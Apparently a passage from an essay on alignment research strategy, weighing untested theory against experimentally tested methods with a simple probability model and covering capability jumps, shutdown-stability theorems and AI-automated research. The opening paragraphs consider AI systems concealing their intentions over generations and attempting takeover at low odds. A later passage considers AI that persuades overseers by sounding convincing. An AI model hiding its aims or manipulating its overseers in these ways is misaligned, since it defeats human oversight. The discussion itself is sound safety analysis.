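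The alignment researcher in the discussion thought this kind of scenario was possible but very unlikely, because all six generations would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Real systems would sometimes fail to hide them, and people would see increasingly large failures in systems already doing real jobs. If a model revealed its intentions only once in 10,000 tasks, a million tasks would produce about a hundred warnings. Another participant added that an AI with a 10% chance of success might try anyway if it expected more powerful rivals later.

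So there would probably be warnings, but somebody would have to draw the right lesson from them. Several readers complained that developers patch each failure without fixing the underlying problem. One added that after every patch, the improved safeguards are tested only on systems that still can't win. The researcher partly agreed, saying that if things went badly it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all". For that reason, a theory that identifies which failures share a cause could be valuable even if progress is gradual.

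*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) measures safety by how reliably, or how soon, an agent shuts down. It proves, for two kinds of agent, that a small enough change to the environment won't make safety much worse. For one of them, it also limits how fast safety can decline under somewhat larger changes. Suppose an agent shuts down 99% of the time in tests, and that rate can fall by at most one percentage point per unit of change. After two units, the agent will still shut down at least 97% of the time. After sixty, the guaranteed minimum is only 39%, whether the change came in one leap or in sixty small steps.

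To use such a theorem, people need to know how large the change is, and they disagree about this. One participant in the discussion of the book remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Most differences between the countries don't affect most machines. But an appliance made for America's 120 volts may burn out on Australia's 230, and someone who understands how voltage affects a motor can predict this without testing one there.

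For the same reason, good behaviour by present models doesn't settle the question. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for staff at Anthropic, says that most large language models of the time were pretty well aligned but still considers the problem unsolved. Some also argue that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, the reverse of what Soares claims. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* tries to reconcile the two claims and suggests that their supporters disagree partly because they assume different amounts of human supervision. If so, people could learn something by giving systems more autonomy in stages and measuring which good behaviours last.

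### How reliable an untested theory has to be

Suppose there is a jump, or a gap that has the same effect. It doesn't yet follow that theory is a better bet than experiment, as an invented model shows. Methods tested on present systems have a 60% chance of holding up after smooth progress and a 5% chance after a jump. An untested theory has a chance t of helping in either case. If the probability of a jump is p, the tested methods hold up with probability

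0.6(1 − p) + 0.05p = 0.6 − 0.55p.

The theory is the better bet if t is larger than that, which means

p > (0.6 − t)/0.55.

| Chance t that the theory helps | Theory is the better bet if a jump is |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | more than about 55% likely |
| 0.15 | more than about 82% likely |
| 0.03 | never |

In the last row, the theory is the worse choice even if a jump is certain, because the tested methods still have their 5% chance. Two people who both consider a jump 70% likely can disagree about what to do if they assign different values to t. The tested methods then have a 21.5% chance, so someone who puts t at 0.3 should choose the theory, and someone who puts it at 0.15 should choose the tested methods.

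A field can pursue both theory and tested methods. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, and people can tell which one to rely on, adding a theory with t = 0.15 to the tested methods raises the chance of success by 6 percentage points after smooth progress and by 14 after a jump. How much theory to support therefore still depends on whether people expect a jump, but even those who expect smooth progress have some reason to want it. In both cases, the benefit is proportional to t.

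*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* sorts researchers into two camps. "Prosers" tend to expect gradual progress and value experiments, while "Poets" tend to expect jumps and value solving problems on paper before they appear. Yudkowsky objected to the reviewer's description of him as a Poet. He agreed that nobody will solve the problem by adjusting systems weak enough to be safe and hoping that their good behaviour carries over. But he didn't think paper solutions would work either, and he wanted humanity to stop and first find ways to make people more intelligent. In terms of the model, he considers p high and t very low, and looks for a third option.

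Nobody can measure t directly. The anonymous critic who answered Altair argued that a theory which explains nothing about humans or current models may explain nothing about the first powerful AI either. Theorists correctly reply that nobody can run experiments on a superintelligence before one exists, so nobody should reject a theory merely for lacking such a test. But being unable to test a theory doesn't make it more reliable, so it gives no reason to put t at 0.3 rather than 0.03.

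A jump could also invalidate the theory. Ngo argued in 2021 that if people in 2008 had learned that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less confident in their theories, even without knowing what the revolution would be. Yudkowsky answered that this gives no reason to suspect one particular assumption rather than another. He was right about that, but a general loss of confidence still lowers t. If t is 0.15 after smooth progress and 0.04 after a jump, the theory is worse than the tested methods in both cases.

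People can estimate t better by examining a theory's assumptions. For instance, Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models should fit more capable agents better, provided its assumptions about the environment still hold, and researchers can check this today on agents of different ability. But a regularity that experimenters have found only in transformers could vanish if developers switched to another kind of network. Comparing weak and strong agents would also help settle Ngo's doubt about learning from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence.

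Reasons to trust a theory can still hold after a jump in capability, and some of them come from experiments. A prediction that has held from weak agents to strong ones is better evidence about still stronger agents than an untested prediction. It isn't conclusive, because the next increase in capability may give the system new options.

### Deadlines and automated research

A researcher can expect jumps in capability without expecting them soon. *Critical review* predicts jumps because present AI lacks several key properties of human thinking, each of which will probably take a real advance to achieve. For the same reason, it places powerful AI further away than Christiano or Yudkowsky does. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, expect approximately continuous progress but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on measures that developers could quickly add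 to their present methods. They grant that some other approaches might give more general theoretical guarantees, but they don't know whether those approaches will be ready in time.

The deadline affects t, which is the chance that theorists finish the theory in time multiplied by the chance that the finished theory helps. Suppose a finished theory has a 30% chance of helping. If theorists have a 50% chance of finishing in time, t is 0.15, and theory is the better choice if a jump is more than about 82% likely. If a closer deadline cuts the chance of finishing to 10%, t is 0.03, and quick experimental results are the better choice even if a jump is certain.

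AI systems that do research could reverse this by making theory much faster to produce. In 2021, Ngo gave this as a reason for optimism, saying that AI systems would at some point do most of the work on alignment. Christiano expected AI to be useful for alignment before it became catastrophically dangerous. He argued that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. *Critical review* is less confident, because it may be much easier to define success exactly in AI research than in alignment, and developers need such a definition to train a system on the task.

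Yudkowsky granted that an AI might prove one very hard theorem by combining many shallow patterns with an enormous search, without thinking about mathematics as deeply as people do. He denied that this has much in common with solving alignment, which he thought would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in detail. He considered both among the most dangerous things an AI could do.

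People would still have to check a machine's work even if the machine were harmless. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, whoever wrote it, but it can't verify that the definitions capture the right thing, and getting the definitions right is often the hardest part of agent theory.

Christiano answers that in almost every field, checking a proposal is much easier than coming up with it. He and others have hoped to divide a long argument into small pieces that people can check separately. *Critical review* doubts that this works outside formal proofs. To follow a complicated informal argument, a reader may first have to learn a new way of thinking about the subject, and nobody can learn that from one small piece.

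Suppose that, in the model, automation raises the chance that someone finishes a theory in time from 50% to 90%. If the finished theory still has a 30% chance of helping, t rises from 0.15 to 0.27, and theory becomes the better bet once a jump is more than 60% likely. But if people can't tell good theories from bad ones, the theory they adopt might have only a 10% chance of helping. Then t falls to 0.09, which is lower than it was without automation.

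When AI systems produce the theories, predictions about existing systems therefore matter more, whether or not people expect jumps in capability. Someone who receives ten rival theories of agency from an AI system can check which ones correctly predict the behaviour of networks the AI had no information about. If none of them predicts anything, that person has to judge them by how convincing they sound, and an AI trained on human approval may have become very good at sounding convincing.
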